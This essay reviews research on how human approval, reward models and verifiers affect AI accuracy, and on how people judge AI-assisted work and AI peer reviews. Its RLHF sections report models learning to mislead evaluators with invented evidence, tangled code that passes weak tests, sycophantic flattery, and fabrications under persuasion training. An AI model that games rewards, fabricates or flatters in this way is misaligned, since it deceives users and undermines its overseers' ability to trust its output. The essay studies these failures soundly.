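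Readers also care about more than accuracy. Someone who learns that a friend's letter of condolence came from a chatbot may feel let down even if every sentence in it is true. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment with 565 people in which identical paintings seemed less beautiful and less meaningful under an AI label. This seems reasonable, because people often care how a painting came to exist as well as how it looks. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that only 19 per cent of news readers surveyed were comfortable with news made by AI, and 30 per cent with news made by AI and people together. Such readers have a reason to want the label even when the article is correct. But a preference about authorship isn't evidence about a headline's accuracy, which is what the participants who marked down labelled headlines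 were asked to judge.

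## Does training AI on human approval make it convincing rather than correct?

The standard way to train LLMs on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In theory, it makes a model more accurate where people can recognise accuracy and merely more convincing where they can't. Researchers disagree about how often RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate in practice, partly because the best-known experiment had serious faults.

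### How the training works

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions in many ways, good and bad. First, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, usually fitted so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores would each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead would win 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the LLM writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the LLM from drifting too far from its original version. Developers need the reward model because people could never rate so many answers.

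Nothing in this procedure checks an answer against the ground truth. Accuracy counts only as far as raters notice it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to a feature that raters overvalue. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

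Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes.

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an equally polished wrong one 60 per cent of the time, and the more polished of two correct answers 70 per cent of the time. Before this training, the model answers a hard tax question with a plain correct answer half the time and a polished wrong one the other half. By the first formula, raters will prefer the polished wrong answer about 61 per cent of the time. Training with $\beta = 1$ makes the model give that answer 61 per cent of the time. Training with $\beta = 4$ amplifies the raters' mild preference, and the model gives the polished wrong answer 85 per cent of the time.

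When both answers to a question are equally polished, the same training with $\beta = 4$ raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 84 per cent. So the effect of RLHF on accuracy depends on whether the correct answers also look better.

For light training, the change in how often a feature appears is roughly

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of the original answers that have the feature, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it. When $p$ is close to zero there is little to amplify, which should protect a model that already answers a question reliably. The protection is limited, though. If the polished wrong answer started at 2 per cent instead of 50, training with $\beta = 4$ would still raise it to about 11 per cent.

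Shapira and colleagues' main concern is sycophancy, which they define as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score those answers higher, and training will make the model agree more with false beliefs. In their computational experiments, the rewards for agreeing and for correcting the user often differed, and these differences changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

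### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people by comparing two small models before and after RLHF. One, based on Llama-2-7B, answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote short programs.

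They tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest of its tests. This was meant to imitate human checking, because programmers in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

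Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The false positive rate, also called the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
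|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 on programming, while the outputs became hardly any more correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Their approval rate rose by only 6 points there. Since about half the answers were correct, evaluators had probably become less willing to accept correct answers as well as more willing to accept wrong ones. General leniency can't explain this, because they had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

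The evaluators' explanations suggest how training changed the reading model's arguments. Both versions invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, and the original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained version argued consistently. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics that an evaluator found persuasive.

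The model trained on programming wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's attempt. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazier.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had gone wrong in ways that favoured the result. They accept that training on human feedback (RLHF) can create a motive to mislead, but argue that this experiment shows little about how often standard RLHF does so.

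In the reading task, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The LLM saw only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether these openings contained enough to settle the question, and in 86 to 88 per cent of cases it judged that they did not. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to be persuasive, not to be right. In Chandna and colleagues' own run of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

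They then fixed the set-up and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Both models now received the whole story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the LLM reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from no better than chance to just over 70 per cent, and the reward rose too.

When they put the truncated stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, and that fall had been the sign of a model exploiting its reward. The original pattern may depend on an old model or on the wording of its instructions. The new instructions also referred to a check that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. This would discourage invented evidence, but most raters don't have such a check.

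Chandna and colleagues looked at the programming task in less detail. The model's input cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code. The researchers would be somewhat surprised, however, if this explained most of the effect.

In a response published with the critique, Wen's group said they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and earlier research had also used judges who couldn't see the story. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so. They stood by the word "unintended" because they had never instructed the language model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so, but they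 accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, since someone who rates a summary of a 60-page report may well not open the report. The defence of truncation is weaker, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions the missing story. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the consequences.

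So the experiment can't support the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged. It does show that a model trained against a judge who couldn't check its claims learned to write arguments that misled people who could check them, at least when those people had three minutes. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less, which suggests that the reward was a large part of the problem.

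Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the repaired experiment with human evaluators. Their model was right 72 per cent of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers were. If people accepted 70 per cent of them, as in Wen and colleagues' study, they would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 responses. The original model was right about 52 per cent of the time and had a false positive rate of 47 per cent, so people would have accepted about 22. People could therefore be fooled slightly less often overall even though each wrong answer had become much harder to catch.

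### What people vote for

The cues that people reward are easier to identify because public leaderboards collect large numbers of votes. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes, and Wen and colleagues note that companies use such feedback to train, evaluate and advertise their models.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang separated a model's strength from its style by adding style to the ranking formula. The chance that model A beats model B then depends on the difference in their strengths plus a term for each difference in style, such as length, headings, bold type and lists. Of the style features, length had by far the largest influence. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while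 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Tone also matters, but less. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and that emojis made almost no difference.

Neither correction proves that voters were misled. An answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case removing the effect of length removes some real quality along with the padding. Li and colleagues make this point and suggest randomised trials.

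References allow a sharper test because readers can check whether a source supports the claim beside it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an LLM classified the citations by whether the linked page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones were (0.285).

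This is a correlation, and the answers with more irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. If the citations did win votes, a reward model trained on such votes would learn to score answers higher for having citations, whether or not the citations support anything.

Specialists seem to be more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, voters preferred correctly attributed citations, and length mattered less than half as much as on Search Arena (0.141 against 0.334). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for length and content. It found that researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but preferred fewer citations overall.

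Developers often use LLMs in place of human raters, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources. All four favoured a wide range of citations more strongly than the researchers did. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers had no clear preference on length.

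### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

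The tests before release had much the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive. The company began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

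OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so the buttons may not have been the main cause. It published no figures on accuracy, and much of the behaviour it described, such as fuelling anger, isn't factual error. The episode is still good evidence that users' approval can rise while the model gets worse by its developer's own standards. OpenAI recognised this failure within days, but a subtly wrong answer about a drug interaction would take longer to notice.

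### Persuasion and accuracy

A model can also be trained on how much it changes people's minds, which is closer to rewarding credibility than training on approval is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 LLMs, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. An LLM did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

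Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. The system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. For the Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers attribute this difference to OpenAI's later training, whose details they couldn't see.

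The evidence is against the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Persuasiveness was instead associated with the number of checkable claims, whether true or false. Models that made more of these claims also got more of them wrong, perhaps because they ran out of good ones.

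In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the LLMs made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. But training Llama models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations, with no reward model, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and left persuasion about the same.

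Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) pushed this kind of training much further in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and convince a simulated juror, also an LLM. The reward was based almost entirely on the change in the juror's belief in a conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims that had no basis in it. With a sceptical juror, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six over 100 steps of training.

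Here, false information accompanied larger changes in belief, unlike in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The juror was a model, and invented evidence is probably more persuasive in a trial with little real evidence than in a debate about taxes, where true facts are plentiful. The same LLM also acted as the juror and counted the fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both.

When the researchers asked the models whether the fabricated claims were true, the models accepted some of them, so those fabrications weren't lies in the ordinary sense. The models also got worse at recognising the fabrications as training went on. A model can become more misleading and less able to report that it is misleading people. Combining penalties for misleading tactics with guidance on acceptable ones and a few good examples gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty.

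### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can have a program check each answer, for instance by running tests on the code, instead of relying on human raters' preferences. The reward depends only on passing the check, so in principle this trains the model for accuracy instead of credibility. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become an important way to improve LLMs' reasoning.

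The checker can also be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a "hack" as an incorrect answer that the checker accepts, which is a gullibility error made by a program. According to Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, whether such errors matter depends on their pattern. Earlier analyses had assumed that checkers err at random, and random errors mostly just slow training. But real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. For example, if a checker never tests programs on very large numbers, programs that fail only on those numbers always earn full marks, and the model can learn to write programs that don't handle them.

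In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from an automatic check that was too easy to pass, with no human approval involved. The resulting programs misled people because people check programs in much the same way.

Training a model against a good checker doesn't make its correct work easy to recognise either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, its accuracy rose, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness alone made a model's written reasoning slightly harder to follow, by 2.1 points on a legibility score assigned by another LLM. Reward models may not correct for this, since in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) their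 scores had almost no relation to how useful a piece of reasoning was to a weaker model. Rewarding checked answers can thus replace some cases of people believing wrong answers with cases of people doubting correct answers that they can't follow.

Nobody seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human study on a leading model from 2026, so we don't know whether the newer training has made wrong answers more or less convincing. The effect probably varies by task. A program can check the arithmetic in a market report but can't easily check whether its advice is sound, so developers still depend on people or other LLMs to judge the advice.

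## Do people know how good their own AI-assisted work is?

People who use AI to write a report or solve a problem are usually the first to evaluate the result, since they decide when it is good enough to hand in. Unlike later readers, they know how they made it and what they checked, but they still often think it is better than it is. They also overrate work they do alone, so a fair test has to compare how much AI changes their performance with how much it changes their opinion of it.

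### Higher scores and the same overestimate

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some people had GPT-4o in a chat window and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many problems they had got right. In the second of two experiments, 245 people had the AI and 207 didn't, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

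| | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's average score by 3.6 points and their average guess of their own score by 3.5, so it left the overestimate almost unchanged. The title of Aalto University's news item, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore overstates AI's role.

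The evidence that AI makes self-assessment worse comes from the first experiment. All 246 participants had GPT-4o, and the researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. Their statistical model relates a person's guess to the score that the person's skill would earn on average:

$$\text{guess} = 20\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{z(\text{score}/20) + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

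$\Phi$ reverses the $z$ function, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The bias $b$ is the general tendency to guess too high, and the noise $\sigma$ is above 1 when people know little about their own skill. Without AI, $b$ was 0.23 and $\sigma$ was 1.78, so someone who would score 6 guesses about 9, while someone who would score 14 guesses about 13. This is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. With AI, $b$ was 0.45 and $\sigma$ was 1.01, and the same two people guess about 9 and 17. The effect largely disappears, but only because the stronger performer now guesses too high as well.

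Comparing the two groups in the second experiment is fairer because they took part in the same study, so I put more weight on their nearly equal overestimates than on the difference from the older sample.

People seem to overestimate their own scores largely because they overestimate the AI. In the first experiment, participants guessed that GPT-4o would get 17.7 problems right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They guessed 16.5 for themselves and scored 13.0. They were right to place themselves slightly below the AI, but they overestimated both scores by about four points. Most of their prompts were little more than copies of the question, and someone who mostly passes on an AI's answers will naturally expect to score about as well as the AI. People without AI must have overestimated their scores for some other reason, so the two groups' equal overestimates in the second experiment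 may be partly a coincidence.

Participants could barely tell which of their answers were right. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.62. Lay readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who only read a chatbot's answers, did almost as well. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on self-assessment, offers a possible reason: a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so people can no longer judge their own competence from their work.

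Aalto University also reports that people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. In the first experiment, this was clear for only one of three measures of literacy, technical understanding. Its correlation with overestimation was 0.21, so it accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Knowing how LLMs work didn't protect people from overconfidence, but it is unlikely to be a major cause.

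The size of the overestimate depends on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a language model had answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and estimated their score at 17 out of 20 would be underestimating it. People can underestimate their scores on other tests too. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, the group without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted on a six-question test, and the group with ordinary AI help scored 0.53 points higher than predicted. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

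### Worse answers and more confidence

AI can also make people more confident and their answers worse. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In four experiments, people with access to the AI chose whether to ask it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically.

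In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent with it. In the replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The last three experiments also measured accuracy and offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, with a 10-cent penalty for each wrong one and nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
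|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Only the third experiment asked about confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 in the unpaid group without AI and 75.9 in the one with it. People working alone were about as confident as they were accurate, while people with AI were 66 points more confident than accurate. Confidence ratings aren't quite probabilities, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

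Pay made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. In all three experiments, pay raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. It also made them decline more often in the fourth and fifth experiments, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. But paid participants with AI still did worse than unpaid participants without it. Based on the fourth experiment's averages, a person under the payment rule would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

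Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer, but participants could also have kept the same threshold and been wrong about how likely the AI's answers were to be right. Under the payment rule, anyone more than 50 per cent sure should answer, and paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5.

### What the film questions cannot show

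Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong, so their results can't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. People who followed these models' advice might well have done better than people working alone.

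The results also can't show that people were foolish to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that delegating to the AI wasn't sensible, because it was unreliable. But participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to make it fail. With an assistant that gets three answers in four correct, confidence of 76 would be about right, and saying "I don't know" less often would usually be an improvement. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with advice that is mostly right.

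The scoring may also have exaggerated the fall in accuracy. For the question about the vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, but the model wrongly named a Fiat 500. A participant could therefore earn the point with a vague guess and lose it by copying the model's answer. This doesn't affect the results on confidence or declining.

Bad advice can lower accuracy on more serious subjects too. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

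Capraro told IBM that participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgement rather than weighing a second opinion. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, a paper from Capraro's own university, Milano-Bicocca, reports nearly the opposite from experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers. People gave their own judgement too much weight, and they lost the most by doing so when the adviser was very good. The findings may differ because few people have an opinion about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so they have nothing to weigh the advice against.

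People's confidence seems to change little with the AI's accuracy. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people who used GPT-4o on LSAT problems got about 65 per cent right, and their average confidence was about 80. People who used Step 3.5 Flash on the film questions got 10 per cent right, and their average confidence was 76. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions were different, but it fits Shaw and Nave's finding that faulty advice did not lower people's confidence.

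### Confidence in one's own checking

Users may also think their work is good because they have checked it. In Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), *Beyond Correctness*, 145 first-year software engineering students kept journals covering 962 exchanges with AI. They were more confident in their evaluation when an output seemed perfect than when it seemed to have minor flaws. But an output can seem perfect because the student missed its flaws, so students may be highly confident in evaluations that missed errors. The journals can't show how often this happened, because their only measure of correctness was the students' own judgment.

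When the students did intervene, it was usually because the output didn't suit the task, for instance because it was too generic. Such problems accounted for about 74 per cent of their 172 interventions, and only 17 per cent concerned mistakes. A student who has reworked an output to suit a project may reasonably feel that she has improved it, even if she hasn't checked whether its claims are true.

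Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. On harder problems, participants stayed confident that their AI-assisted solutions were right but became less sure that they could prove it. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants and no control group, so they can't show that AI caused this.

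### How much developers think AI helps

People also have to judge how much AI improved their work, which means estimating how it would have gone without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

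The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The developers reported their own time on each task, so losing track of time doesn't easily explain the mistake. But they lacked a direct comparison, since nobody does the same task both with and without AI. To estimate AI's effect, they would have had to average over many tasks of varying difficulty in their heads. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap in perception. The trial also measured only time, which is one part of productivity.

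METR did not find the same slowdown in a new experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18 per cent for ten developers from the original trial and by 4 per cent for the new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

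Developers still seem to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, though this is harder to show. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) discusses an overall speedup of 6 per cent, while the developers reported a much larger one. If the experiment missed the biggest gains, some of that difference comes from measurement error rather than the developers' misjudgement.

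Speed can also be a poor guide to how much better someone's work has become. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much the work's value had increased ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The dashboard may add little to her project, since she would never have thought it worth building without AI.

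METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had estimated a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Such overestimates are easy to make in coding because developers see so much of the code they produce. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents that worked alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 20 per cent. A developer who judges her progress by the amount of code will think she has gained far more than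 one who counts releases.

The largest recent self-reports come from Anthropic. In November 2026, METR reported that staff using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 12 refers to individual work with the newest model, while the 1.9 refers to the company's progress over a whole year, which also depends on computing power, so the gap doesn't show that staff overestimated their productivity sixfold. But METR warned that the informal staff polls were not firm evidence, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*.

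## How do perceived and measured quality compare for AI-written peer reviews?

The people who read AI-written peer reviews are well placed to judge them. Reviewers know the field, authors know their own paper better than anyone, and an expert with the manuscript can check most of the criticisms. Researchers have surveyed what people thought of AI reviews and had experts check individual criticisms, which makes it possible to compare perceived and measured quality.

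A review's overall quality is harder to measure. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, 2026) point out that survey ratings are prone to bias and that a paper's later citations depend partly on how popular its topic is. Features of the text, such as requests for changes or references to particular figures, are easy to count, but a review can contain plenty of them and still be wrong. Kuznetsov and colleagues combined such counts with LLM ratings and found no consistent fall in the quality of the typical review at leading AI conferences, though many researchers believe quality has fallen.

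### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one AI review alongside its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which they built on GPT-5, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It examined aspects of each paper, such as its equations and experiments, in five stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews, which gave no score or recommendation.

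Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them could then fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI. They sent in 5,834 responses, rating their agreement with each statement on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Quality of the review | Advantage of AI reviews (points) |
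|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

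The AI reviews appeared better at finding errors and also more likely to contain errors of their own. These findings are compatible, because a reviewer who raises more points will usually find more real errors and make more mistaken criticisms.

The published differences pool everyone's responses, but the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 2,500 of the 3,825 responses about human reviews but only 575 of the 2,009 about AI reviews. That imbalance alone could make AI reviews score higher. If authors gave every review a 0 and everyone else gave every review a 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though, because authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and their overseers did.

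Goldberg and colleagues found that authors favour positive reviews and that evaluators favour long ones. Both preferences may have made the AI reviews seem better, since they never recommended rejecting a paper and some AAAI respondents thought they were too long.

The AI label probably didn't inflate the ratings, since knowing that AI might be involved made meta-reviewers harsher in an earlier experiment. But AAAI's respondents work in AI, and 57.8 per cent said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful, which may have raised their ratings. They also chose to take part, and authors rated at most 2.5 per cent of the AI reviews, so the ratings may not reflect what most authors thought.

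Many respondents who liked the AI reviews apparently didn't change their minds because of them. Of the respondents, 53.9 per cent found the reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not, but only 13.8 per cent of the reviewers and their overseers said an AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested how well their system could find errors. They had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors, one at a time, into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system's reviews identified 63.9 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.9 per cent for reviews the model wrote from a single prompt.

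The system found 76.4 per cent of the planted errors in equations, proofs and the like, but only 44.8 per cent of those that concerned a paper's significance. This fits the written comments in the survey, where the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. However, two people who independently inspected 35 of the planted errors agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a review, including three of the seven that concerned significance. A good reviewer might have ignored the rest.

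No human reviewers took the test, so it can't confirm the survey's finding that AI reviews are better than human ones at identifying technical errors. It also didn't count false criticisms, so a system that objected to every sentence in a paper would be credited with finding all the planted errors, even though its reviews would be useless to authors.

Biswas and colleagues did look for mistakes in the AI reviews themselves. They ran the 1,356 references in 100 reviews through a tool that detects invented citations, then inspected the ten it flagged as doubtful. Only one was wrong, and it cited a real paper but gave the wrong venue.

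### Checking criticisms one at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) counted false criticisms as well as good ones. The researchers collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, along with the journals' human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts that the human reviewers had seen. The models could read the supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for sites where the published version might appear.

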